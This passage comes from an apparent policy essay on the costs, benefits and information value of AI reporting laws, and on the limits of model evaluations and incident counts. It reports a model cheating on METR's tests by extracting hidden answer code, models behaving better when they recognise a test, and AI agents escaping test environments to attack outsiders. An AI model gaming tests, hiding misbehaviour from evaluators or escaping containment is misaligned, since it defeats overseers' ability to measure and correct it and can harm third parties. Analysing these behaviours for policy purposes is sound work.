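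Commerce estimated that the survey would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly a sixth of one employee's time. Commerce didn't convert the hours into dollars or put a value on the benefits. It planned to use OMB's existing approval for surveys of the defence industry and saw no need to change that approval's cost estimate.

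Commerce did better than EPA at naming the decisions the data would inform. The government would use the data to decide whether to support the development of particular kinds of model, which models were secure enough for military products, and whether it needed to invest in defences against dangerous capabilities. None of these is a decision to restrict a model, and Commerce didn't say what test results would lead to any of them. But an analyst could have used this list to work out a value for the data.

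CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, objected that quarterly reports were too heavy a burden and asked for one or two a year. This objection is hard to reconcile with Commerce's estimate that reporting would take a sixth of one employee's time, unless the estimate was much too low. CCIA's stronger objection was that the department would also have to review a large amount of information quickly. Commerce had published no estimate of what that review would require.

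Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

### The European AI Act

In the impact assessment published with its 2021 draft of the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 system. Checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights but did not give them a total value.

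The estimate doesn't cover the duties of frontier developers because the European Parliament and the member states added the provisions on general-purpose models during negotiations, after the Commission had finished its assessment. The EU therefore adopted the strictest current reporting regime for frontier AI without an official estimate of its costs or benefits.

| Analysis | Estimated cost | Main benefit claimed | Decision the data would inform |
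|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas reporting, 2009 | $132m in the first year, then $89m a year | Better climate policy | Future policies, not specified |
| Cyber incident reporting, 2024 | $2.6bn over 11 years | Faster warnings, better knowledge of attackers | Mainly whom to warn and help |
| Commerce's AI proposal, 2024 | 5,000 hours a year | Better-informed defence policy | Which models to support, use or defend against |
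| EU AI Act, 2021 | €9,000 to €14,500 per high-risk system | Safety and fundamental rights | Mainly enforcement of the act itself |

### Disclosure rules in court

An agency can also lose a rule in court if its analysis is weak. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that would have required companies to include shareholders' board candidates in the voting materials they send out. The court found that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits" and had failed to estimate costs it could have estimated, such as what companies would spend opposing those candidates.

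A 2023 case is closer to AI reporting because it involved a rule that only required disclosure. The SEC wanted companies to publish daily figures on purchases of their own shares and explain why they bought them. It said it couldn't quantify many of the rule's effects. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had suggested ways to do so, and a different appeals court ruled that the SEC had neither tried them nor explained why not. The court gave the SEC 30 days to repair the analysis and threw out the rule when it failed to do so.

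Courts don't always require agencies to quantify a rule's benefits. In 2014 the court that had decided *Business Roundtable* reviewed an SEC rule requiring companies to find out whether their products contained minerals that might be funding armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The estimated initial cost was $3 billion to $4 billion. The court accepted that the SEC couldn't calculate how much the rule would do for peace in central Africa, and noted that Congress had ordered it. The court struck down part of the rule, but on free speech grounds.

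A federal agency that required AI reports without a clear order from Congress would probably be more vulnerable to a challenge over its cost-benefit analysis than one that had such an order. Claiming that nobody can value the information would be unwise, because an opponent could cite EPA's study of the five-day rat test, which estimated the value of information about chemicals. The state laws are safer from this challenge because legislatures don't have to publish a cost-benefit analysis.

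### Counting the same gain twice

An agency that does value its information can make the opposite mistake and count the same benefit twice, once for the report and once for the rule it leads to. Suppose the regulator from the earlier example adopts the 80%/20% report. It raises a flag in 26% of situations, and each time she imposes the strict rule. The analysis for that rule will show a net benefit of about $5.4 billion, the amount by which it lowers the expected cost after a flag. A 26% chance of gaining $5.4 billion is worth about $1.4 billion, which is the value of the report.

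The report and the rule share this gain. The regulator wouldn't have imposed the rule without the report, and the report would have been worthless if she had no power to impose the rule. Each analysis is correct for its own decision, since she has already paid for the report by the time she considers the rule. But adding the two benefits together to claim $2.8 billion for the whole programme counts the shared gain twice. Supporters of AI reporting make the same mistake if they credit a transparency law with the benefits of the rules it leads to, then count those benefits again when defending the rules.

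Agencies have mostly avoided double counting by not estimating the value of information. But a precise-looking cost estimate tends to outweigh a written description of benefits. The cost estimate may also be incomplete. Commerce counted the hours companies would spend on its survey but not the expected loss if somebody stole the answers, although it called the information "extremely sensitive".

### A break-even for AI reporting

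The Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry seems to be the only official estimate of what reporting would cost frontier developers. At $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million a year, which probably covers little beyond filling in the survey. A rule that made developers run new tests, or pay for the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, would cost far more. The California working group expected low costs but gave no figure.

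For illustration, suppose the cost is $50 million, or $5 million for each of ten developers. The 80%/20% report is worth $1.4 billion to a regulator who always acts on it. If there is only some chance that the government acts on it, and the report is otherwise ignored, the duty pays for itself when

chance of acting × $1.4 billion > $50 million

which means a chance above 3.6%. If the report arrives a fifth of the way through the period, as in the earlier example, its value falls to $1.12 billion and the break-even chance rises to 4.5%.

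That test looks easy to pass because of two assumptions that favour the duty. The first is that developers pay the $50 million once for each decision. If they pay it every year for ten years and the government makes only one such decision, at the start, the total cost is about $351 million at a 7% discount rate, one of the two that Circular A-4 recommends. The second assumption is that the report wrongly flags only 20% of low-risk cases.

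| False-alarm rate | Value if the government always acts | Break-even chance, $50m paid once | Break-even chance, $50m a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.3bn | 2.2% | 15% |
| 20% | $1.4bn | 3.6% | 25% |
| 30% | $0.5bn | 10% | 70% |
| 35% | $0.05bn | 100% | Never breaks even |

The last column is too pessimistic if new models keep raising new decisions, which seems likely. But nobody knows the false-alarm rate of a frontier developer's report, and a change from 20% to 35% takes the duty from clearly worth its cost to worth it only if the government is certain to act. At Commerce's figure of $1 million, paid once, the break-even chance is 0.07% with a 20% false-alarm rate and 2% with a 35% rate. A simple survey is therefore much easier to justify than a duty that requires expensive new tests.

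### Whether break-even analysis helps

In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OMB's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, argued that break-even analysis brings discipline to decisions that would otherwise rest on intuition. An agency that can't estimate a benefit has to say how large it would need to be to justify the rule's costs, and others can then dispute whether a benefit that large is plausible. Often the agency can settle the question by setting a lower or upper limit on the benefit or comparing the case with a similar one. OMB treats break-even analysis as one aid among several, but Sunstein would rely on it in nearly all cases where an agency can't fully quantify the effects.

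Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner replied in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016) that an official can't decide whether to adopt a rule from a break-even figure alone, because she also needs some estimate of the benefit to compare with it. They argued that an official who has an estimate should publish it, and that break-even analysis done without one only makes a guess look like a calculation. They recommended that agencies write down their best estimates, however rough, and improve them as evidence comes in.

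Sunstein's approach works well at the extremes of the table, where no one needs a precise estimate. Few people would claim that the chance of the government ever acting on AI reports is below 0.07%, and few would be confident that it exceeds 70%. Between those extremes, Masur and Posner seem to be right. An official who is told that the duty needs a 25% chance of action will approve it if she already likes it, without having to explain why she thinks the chance is higher.

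Choosing which unknown to solve for can also hide a judgement. A duty costing the same $50 million a year breaks even if it prevents one $60 billion disaster every 1,200 years. This threshold leaves out how a report would prevent the disaster, though it sounds even easier to meet than a 3.6% chance of government action. The chance that officials will act is a more useful threshold because people can compare it with how often officials have acted on similar reports.

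An agency could use both methods by publishing the break-even chance of 3.6% along with its own estimate, say 10%, which implies a net benefit of $90 million. Approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act lasts at most three years, so the agency would have to request a renewal within that time. It could then list the decisions the reports had changed or, if there were none, explain why it still estimated 10%.

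## Valuing information about rare catastrophes

The informational justification seems especially attractive for disasters that have never happened. Economists can estimate how a rule affects innovation in an average year, but their data come from years without a catastrophe, so they are little help in estimating what the rule would be worth in a year with one. A reporting duty seems to avoid this problem, because a legislature can require information without first deciding how likely the disaster is or how much harm it would do.

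A legislature can't show that the information is worth paying for without judging both the prior probability of the disaster and the loss it would cause. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) depends on both, and when the disaster is rare and enormous, a plausible change in either can reduce the value of a report to zero.

### One report and three priors

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $6,000 billion, equivalent to about 680,000 deaths at the chemical studies' figure of $8.8 million per life. A strict rule costs $10 billion whatever happens and cuts the loss to $1,000 billion, so it is worth imposing if the probability of high risk is above 1 in 500. As before, a report flags 80% of high-risk cases and 20% of low-risk ones.

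| Prior probability of high risk | Best choice without a report | Probability after a flag | Probability after a clean report | Value of perfect information ($bn) | EVSI of the report ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | No rule | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | No rule | 1 in 251 | 1 in 4,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 100 | Strict rule | 1 in 26 | 1 in 397 | 9.9 | 0 |

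With a prior of 1 in 1,000, correct flags save an average of $4.0 billion and false ones waste $2.0 billion, so the report is worth $2.0 billion. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, it is worth nothing because even a flag leaves the probability far below the 1 in 500 needed to justify the rule. It is also worth nothing with a prior of 1 in 100, because the rule is justified even after a clean report. So people with these priors disagree about whether to ask for the report as well as whether to regulate.

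The report is useful only if the prior probability of high risk is between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 126. A flag multiplies the odds of high risk by four and a clean report divides them by four, so the highest useful prior is about 16 times the lowest. Raising the stakes moves this range but doesn't widen it.

The size of the loss matters just as much. If the rule always prevents five-sixths of the loss, the report is useful to someone with a prior of 1 in 1,000 only if the catastrophe would cost between about $3 trillion and $48 trillion. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, at the same price per life, the rule would be worth imposing at any probability above about 1 in 730,000, so people with any of the three priors would impose it without reading the report. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* argues for pricing catastrophes openly, through ordinary cost-benefit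 analysis, and claims that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify much more spending on prevention.

A more accurate report could be useful to people whose priors differ more widely. If it caught 81% of high-risk cases and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of low-risk ones, it would have some value at all three priors, though only about $0.4 million at 1 in 100,000. For someone with that prior, cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 1% adds no value, and the benefit begins only at about 0.4%. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that information may not have diminishing returns, and *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) re-examines their observation. A modest reporting duty can therefore be worthless even when a more demanding one would be worth its cost.

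### Barrett's method

Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, proposed a way to value research on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) without choosing a figure in that range. He compares protective measures by how much they lower the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar. Research is worth buying as long as the best measure, with the cost of the research added, still achieves at least as much per dollar as the measure one would have chosen without it. The most one should pay is the average of

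c_before × (Δp_after / Δp_before) − c_after

across the possible findings. Here c is the cost of the most cost-effective measure, Δp is the reduction in probability it achieves, and the subscripts refer to the choice before and after the research. Suppose the best-looking AI rule costs $1 billion and lowers the probability by 10 in a million. If research would identify another rule that costs the same and lowers it by 15 in a million, the research is worth up to $0.5 billion.

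Barrett's example considers two measures against the risks from asteroids, dark comets that telescopes struggle to see, and nuclear war. One is a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect visible asteroids. The other is a year's food for seven billion people, which would cost $1,800 billion and help after any of the three disasters. He assumed each measure would reduce the risks it addresses by between 10% and 90%. His estimate for nuclear war was the least certain, with an annual probability between zero and 1 in 1,000.

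| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in annual probability per $1 billion, asteroid programme | 4 in 100 million | 4 in 100 million |
| Cut in annual probability per $1 billion, food stockpile | 10 in 100 million | 0.2 in 100 million |
| Chance that the stockpile is more cost-effective | 80% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Including one more danger reverses the choice and makes the information five times as valuable. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue more generally that governments should consider all potential catastrophes together, according to a research summary from the American Economic Association. The estimated value of AI reports could likewise change if the same protective measures also guarded against pandemics or cyberattacks by people.

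Barrett calls his models "very simple" and notes that they ignore budgets and most interactions between risks. His formula can also give research a positive value even when the best measure stays the same, in which case EVSI would be zero. If nuclear war is left out, the asteroid programme is almost certain to be the better choice, so most of the $400 million probably doesn't come from the chance that research would change the choice.

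Barrett's method doesn't require a value for the catastrophe, because every measure it compares prevents the same one. This works for a regulator who has already decided to spend money on AI safety and must choose between, say, better security for model weights and more testing. It doesn't help a legislature decide whether to regulate at all, because any rule that lowers the risk even slightly looks better than doing nothing, whatever it costs. The legislature has to put some value on the catastrophe to know when a rule is too expensive. The method also still requires probabilities, which are the most disputed inputs in the case of AI.

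### Losses without a stable average

The example also assumed that a catastrophe has a known cost. Some kinds of disaster have fat-tailed losses, which means that extreme losses, though rare, are common enough to dominate the average. A simple model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest loss that counts and a lower α means a fatter tail. The average loss is αm / (α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. In the next table, m is $1,000 billion, the prior is 1 in 1,000, and the rule again costs $10 billion and prevents five-sixths of any loss.

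| α | Median loss ($bn) | Average loss ($bn) | Best choice without a report | EVSI ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,587 | 3,000 | No rule | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1,782 | 6,000 | No rule | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 1,878 | 11,000 | No rule | 5.3 |
| 1.05 | 1,935 | 21,000 | Strict rule | 4.5 |
| 1.02 | 1,973 | 51,000 | Strict rule | 0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | Infinite | Strict rule | 0 |

The typical catastrophe is similar in every row, yet the value of the report rises from zero to $5.3 billion and falls back to zero. Observation can't settle which row is right, because telling an α of 1.2 from one of 1.05 with reasonable confidence would take roughly 250 catastrophes. *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007) identified this as the central problem in the economics of catastrophic climate change, since limited data reveal little about the most extreme outcomes. It concluded that uncertainty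 about those outcomes could matter more to a cost-benefit analysis than the discount rate or anything else. Reports of small AI incidents have the same limitation, since they mostly describe the part of the distribution that contributes least to the average.

One reply is that losses can't be infinite, because there is only so much to lose. Capping them at $1,000 trillion lowers the average loss in the last row to about $7.9 trillion, and the report is then worth $3.3 billion. The cap makes the calculation possible, but choosing it means setting a dollar value on the worst possible disaster.

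### When nobody can name a probability

A regulator might accept that the risk lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 but refuse to choose a number. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, recommends calculating the value of information for every probability that the evidence allows. His example is a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy, analysed using 12 defensible combinations of evidence and every weighted mixture of them. Perfect information was worth £329 per patient on the reference assumptions, but from £84 to £514 across the whole set. If information had to be worth at least £50 per patient to justify collecting it, collecting it was justified on all of these assumptions, but with a threshold of £250 the answer depended on which assumptions the analyst chose.

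The corresponding range for the AI report in the example is zero to $6.0 billion, and the value is highest when the prior is 1 in 500. If the reporting duty costs $0.3 billion, Iskandar would call the case for it "assumption-dependent".

To get a single answer, the regulator needs a decision rule for when probabilities are unknown. Under one such rule, gamma-maximin, she picks the option with the best worst-case expected result. Without the report, the highest expected cost is $60 billion if she does nothing and $20 billion if she imposes the strict rule, so she imposes it. If she followed the report, her expected cost could be as high as $22 billion, so she would ignore it. She behaves like someone who is sure that the risk is 1 in 100. Sadler (2012) recounts in *Minimax and the Value of Information* that Leonard Savage objected to a similar decision rule in 1954 because it could lead people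 to ignore even extensive information.

Savage suggested minimising the largest possible regret instead, a decision rule called minimax regret. Regret is how much more a choice is expected to cost than the best choice for the true probability. Imposing the rule without a report risks a regret of about $10 billion, if the true probability is 1 in 100,000. Following the report lowers the largest possible regret to about $2.1 billion, so this regulator has good reason to want it. On the same evidence, the same report is therefore worthless under one reasonable decision rule and valuable under another. Sadler notes that critics have also objected that minimax regret can undervalue information.

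Free information can look harmful when probabilities are unknown. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and you can bet on a marble drawn from it, winning 3 if it is black and losing 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 50%, so the bet has an expected gain of 1. Once you know which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from zero to 100%. A gamma-maximin chooser, who judges each option by its lowest possible expected value, would then refuse the bet, so she would pay almost 1 not to be told.

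Bradley and Steele think a decision rule shouldn't require anyone to pay to avoid free evidence. They defend a more permissive rule that excludes an option only if another is better on every probability under consideration. This rule allows people to avoid free evidence but never requires them to. Iskandar shows that even under gamma-maximin, information can't have negative value if the decision-maker can commit beforehand to a plan that ignores it. In the urn example, she could promise to bet regardless of which urn the coin selects.

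The reliability of the report may also be unknown. At a prior of 1 in 1,000, the AI report is worth $3.0 billion if its false-alarm rate is 10% and nothing if the rate is 40%. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) studies people who only partly know how a signal is produced, a case that Blackwell's comparison of information sources does not cover.

### Whether reporting is a real compromise

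Supporters can reply that people with very different priors agree on reporting, and there is some evidence for this. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and transforms the world, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects slower change, like that brought by electricity. In a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both groups of writers supported transparency about safety measures, independent audits and detailed safety reports, partly because they expect these measures to make development safer. They also want metrics that would show early which of their two futures is coming.

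That last wish is a sound informational reason, because it identifies evidence that could change someone's mind. The sceptical writers say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively, so both sides could value a report on the share of a company's research done by its AI systems. Such evidence may narrow disagreements about timing more easily than disagreements about whether a catastrophe is possible at all. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years. Someone who expects the danger to come much later has reason to want early warning in case she is wrong.

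But more information doesn't always reduce disagreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger over the next century. Long discussions and much new material didn't change their views dramatically. The report in the example would also do little to reduce such disagreement. Someone with a prior of 1 in 100 expects it to raise a flag in 20.6% of cases, and someone with a prior of 1 in 100,000 expects 20.0%, so it would take about 18,000 independent reports to show with reasonable confidence which of them was right.

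People with different priors can value the same report if it informs different decisions. So far the only option has been a rule that costs $10 billion. If legislators could choose among rules that each prevent $5,000 billion of the loss but differ in cost, the report could change each person's mind about some of them.

| Prior | Cost of the rules on which the report could change this person's mind |
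|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $12.5 million to $200 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.25 billion to $20 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $12.6 billion to $194 billion |

A sceptic who would never vote for the strict rule might still want the report to help decide on a cheap security requirement. A cheap rule would probably prevent less of the loss, in which case it would have to cost even less for the report to affect the sceptic's vote. Even so, this gives people who disagree a good reason to want the same report, if the legislature is really considering rules across that range of costs.

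A compromise that sets the trigger in advance can also lower the total cost each side expects, even when the report wouldn't change either side's view of the strict rule. Suppose that rule has an even chance of passing without a deal. Someone with a prior of 1 in 100 then expects a total cost of $40 billion, and someone with a prior of 1 in 100,000 expects $5 billion. If they agree to impose the rule only after a flag, those figures fall to about $22 billion and $2 billion.

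The agreement is only political when there is no trigger, no cheaper rule is under discussion and no finding would change anyone's mind. Each side then supports the duty because of how it expects the duty to affect the strict rule's chances, not because of anything it might learn. SB 53, which sets no trigger, is closer to this kind of agreement.

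## What an evaluation or incident report can tell a regulator

The earlier examples used invented error rates, but there is some real evidence about what makes reports on frontier models unreliable. It suggests that a single test score or raw incident count is weak evidence by itself.

### One model, three results

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. Its estimated time horizon depended on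 how METR treated these cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule and covered under the other two. The usual rule makes sense because a model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But finding a flaw in the test is also a skill, which matters to anyone worried about cyberattacks. A regulator would therefore want to see all three figures and the number of cheating attempts.

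METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The inference is reasonable, but it rests mostly on what METR already believed and on OpenAI's own numbers.

The tests were also close to saturated, meaning they were becoming too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. Tasks that take at most a day can't show whether a model could do work that takes a week or a month. A saturated test of dangerous capabilities flags every strong model, so the regulator can't use it to determine which of them are safe. Harder tests solve this problem, but their results are difficult to compare with those of older models.

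Scores can also differ from what a model can do in real use. They are too high if the model saw the test questions in training. They are too low if the testers had little time or poor tools, and attackers may have months to get more out of the same model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns that evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely.

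### Models that recognise a test

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. If dangerous models behave better when they recognise a test, the test detects fewer of them.

Some dangerous models that the test would have caught may recognise it and behave safely. If more than about 44% of them do, the 80%/20% report becomes worthless to the regulator with a prior of 10%, because false alarms then cost more than correct flags save. For a regulator with a prior of 30%, who needs to trust a clean report before dropping a rule, the threshold is a third. If half of those models behaved this way and she didn't know it, relying on clean reports would cost her an average of $1.6 billion.

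METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR, which suggests that the company would notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A report of less misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR says that finding out which is true requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testers don't get in a traditional evaluation before release. Records of how a model behaves in a company's daily work may therefore be more useful to a regulator than another round of tests.

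### What a count of incidents means

The number of incident reports a regulator receives is the product of three things:

reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If use of AI models triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause an incident, and developers report twice the share of incidents, the number of reports triples. A regulator who saw only the total might conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

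The share reported can be very low even in established systems. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of medicines' side effects went unreported. NASA runs a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems, and it warns that the number of reports on a topic can't show how common the problem is. The US aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. That makes the reports more informative about causes, but a rise in reports could simply mean that more people have learned about the waiver.

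Developers can't report what they don't notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many AI harms also happen outside a developer's view, at a customer's business or to someone who has never used the model.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare press reports with mandatory ones. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions.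 The two monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123. The comparison is slightly unfair to the database, since minor collisions aren't news and some of its incidents happened outside California, but it shows that press coverage is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting.

The mileage data provide the missing denominator, the number of miles driven. The number of incidents reported in the press stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the incident count. However, the fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274), so four years of data left the trend in safety uncertain even with a good denominator.

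Frontier AI has no obvious measure of use comparable to miles driven for cars, though the number of tasks or hours of unsupervised work might serve. California's SB 53 requires the state's incident form to ask for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. None of these shows how much people were using the model.

Reports are also comparable only if developers use the same definitions. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the EU's definition of a serious incident covers only actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled when a repeated failure counts as one incident or several. If a flaw affected 1,000 customers, one developer might file a single report and another might file 1,000. The "end date" on the European Commission's draft form could mean the day the developer fixed the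 system or the day the harm stopped.

### What published documents leave out

The latest independent scores suggest that companies' published documents are far from complete. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The indicators had changed and new companies had been added, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

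The index covers much more than safety, including energy use and the treatment of workers who produce training data, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that its models are safe. The index's findings on evaluations matter more to a safety regulator. Companies usually publish evaluation results but often omit details that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

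Scores also depend on the checklist. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 releases of language models on 24 requirements for disclosing how developers had trained them, and the average release met 8.9 (37%). *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector use, gave 39 models an average of 26.9 out of 42 (64%) on documentation questions based on the EU AI Act. The two studies asked different questions about different sets of models, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. All these scores measure whether a company has said something about a topic, not whether what it said is true. A low score shows a lack of public evidence and doesn't prove misconduct, as *Silent Updates* (2026) says of its own scorecard.

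*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies disclose the kinds of risk that later cause harm. It matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that the companies involved made with the SEC, the US securities regulator. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

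This is partly because securities law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and a harm to strangers may never cost the company anything. A duty to disclose can also make disclosures less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies that warned of cybersecurity risks had been more likely to suffer breaches later. That link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of how exposed they were. AI warnings may also be becoming less informative, since the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

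Safety frameworks are also hard to compare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers differ in how they define risk thresholds, how often they test and how much safety margin they leave, so "below our threshold" can mean different things at different companies. California and New York require summaries of risks from internal use, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that both laws leave developers significant discretion over the contents, so these summaries may vary as much as the frameworks do.

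### Making reports more useful

The most useful change would be to decide what each report is for. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on whether incident reports should explain causes, reveal patterns or just identify cases worth investigating. A regulator considering a rule about models' internet access needs to know which tools each model could use, while a regulator deciding whether to warn hospitals needs the product's name and version quickly.

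Once the purpose is clear, standard fields make reports comparable. Aviation investigators can classify an accident's causes at four levels, from a pilot's unsafe act up to the way the organisation was run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes something similar for AI systems that act on their own. It calls for developers to keep logs of the system's activity, records of how it was built and details of its tools, and to give investigators access on request. Forms still need space for free text, because fixed categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other".

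A single incident report can't be both quick and thorough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that deadlines too short for a full analysis produce unreliable reports. The Forum represents large AI developers, which have an interest in longer deadlines, but its point is sound. The European Commission's approach largely solves the problem by asking for a likely cause first and the definitive cause in a final report.

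Outside verification would make reports more credible if the verifier were independent. Developers currently choose whether to let outsiders test their models and on what terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that testers who want access to the next model may soften their findings about the current one. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of this pressure on testers.

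Regulators can also check some claims against each other. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that developers disclose in advance a training run's expected length, computing power, data and resulting capabilities. A model's performance tends to improve predictably with the resources used to train it, so these disclosures should roughly fit together, and the regulator can ask the developer about any that don't.

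Reports at regular intervals would probably be more reliable than reports due at each release. Developers are in a hurry to release models, so they tend to rush anything that could delay a release. A company may also have used a model internally for months before releasing it. However, a quarterly report can miss a new model for up to three months, which is acceptable only if models change slowly enough for the last report to be a fair guide to the next one. California's summaries of internal risk are already quarterly, but its transparency reports are still tied to releases.

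### Public release or confidential filing

Detailed reports can do harm. A full account of a biological weapons evaluation might help someone build a weapon, and training details can reveal a company's costs and release plans to its competitors. Requiring a report on every near miss would fill the gap in SB 53 but might make serious cases harder to find, which is why the Frontier Model Forum prefers to leave near misses to voluntary sharing. Voluntary sharing produced little in commercial spaceflight, however, so a short mandatory form that software can sort seems a better compromise.

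*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different readers different information. Only governments would receive details of how developers train and deploy their models. Information about test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. An incident report for competitors would describe the dangerous use without revealing the model's design or training data. Within government, cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their field.

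Some argue that a government body that receives reports needs secure systems, technical skill, independence and the legal authority to respond. If it lacks the skill, confidential filing is a poor choice, because nobody else can spot errors in the report. Publication lets outside experts find flaws in a test, at no cost to the regulator. But fear of bad press can lead companies to obscure what went wrong, so a public report may be less candid than a confidential one.

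Evaluation methods and results are the best candidates for publication, apart from details that would help an attacker, because outside criticism improves them most. Incident reports are better filed confidentially, with totals published regularly alongside figures for how much the systems were used and how many developers reported. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from sensitive reports before sharing them outside government, but concede that readers may still guess who is involved. Readers would often guess correctly, because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

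## Whether reported information has changed AI rules

The informational justification depends on officials responding to the information in reports. In 2026 California's governor asked for safety measures he had rejected two years earlier. His request came after AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of companies' test environments and attacked outsiders. News of these attacks very probably helped to change his mind, but it is much harder to show that any of that news came from a reporting law.

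Of the four regimes compared earlier, only California's and the EU's were in force at the time.

### The incidents and how they became public

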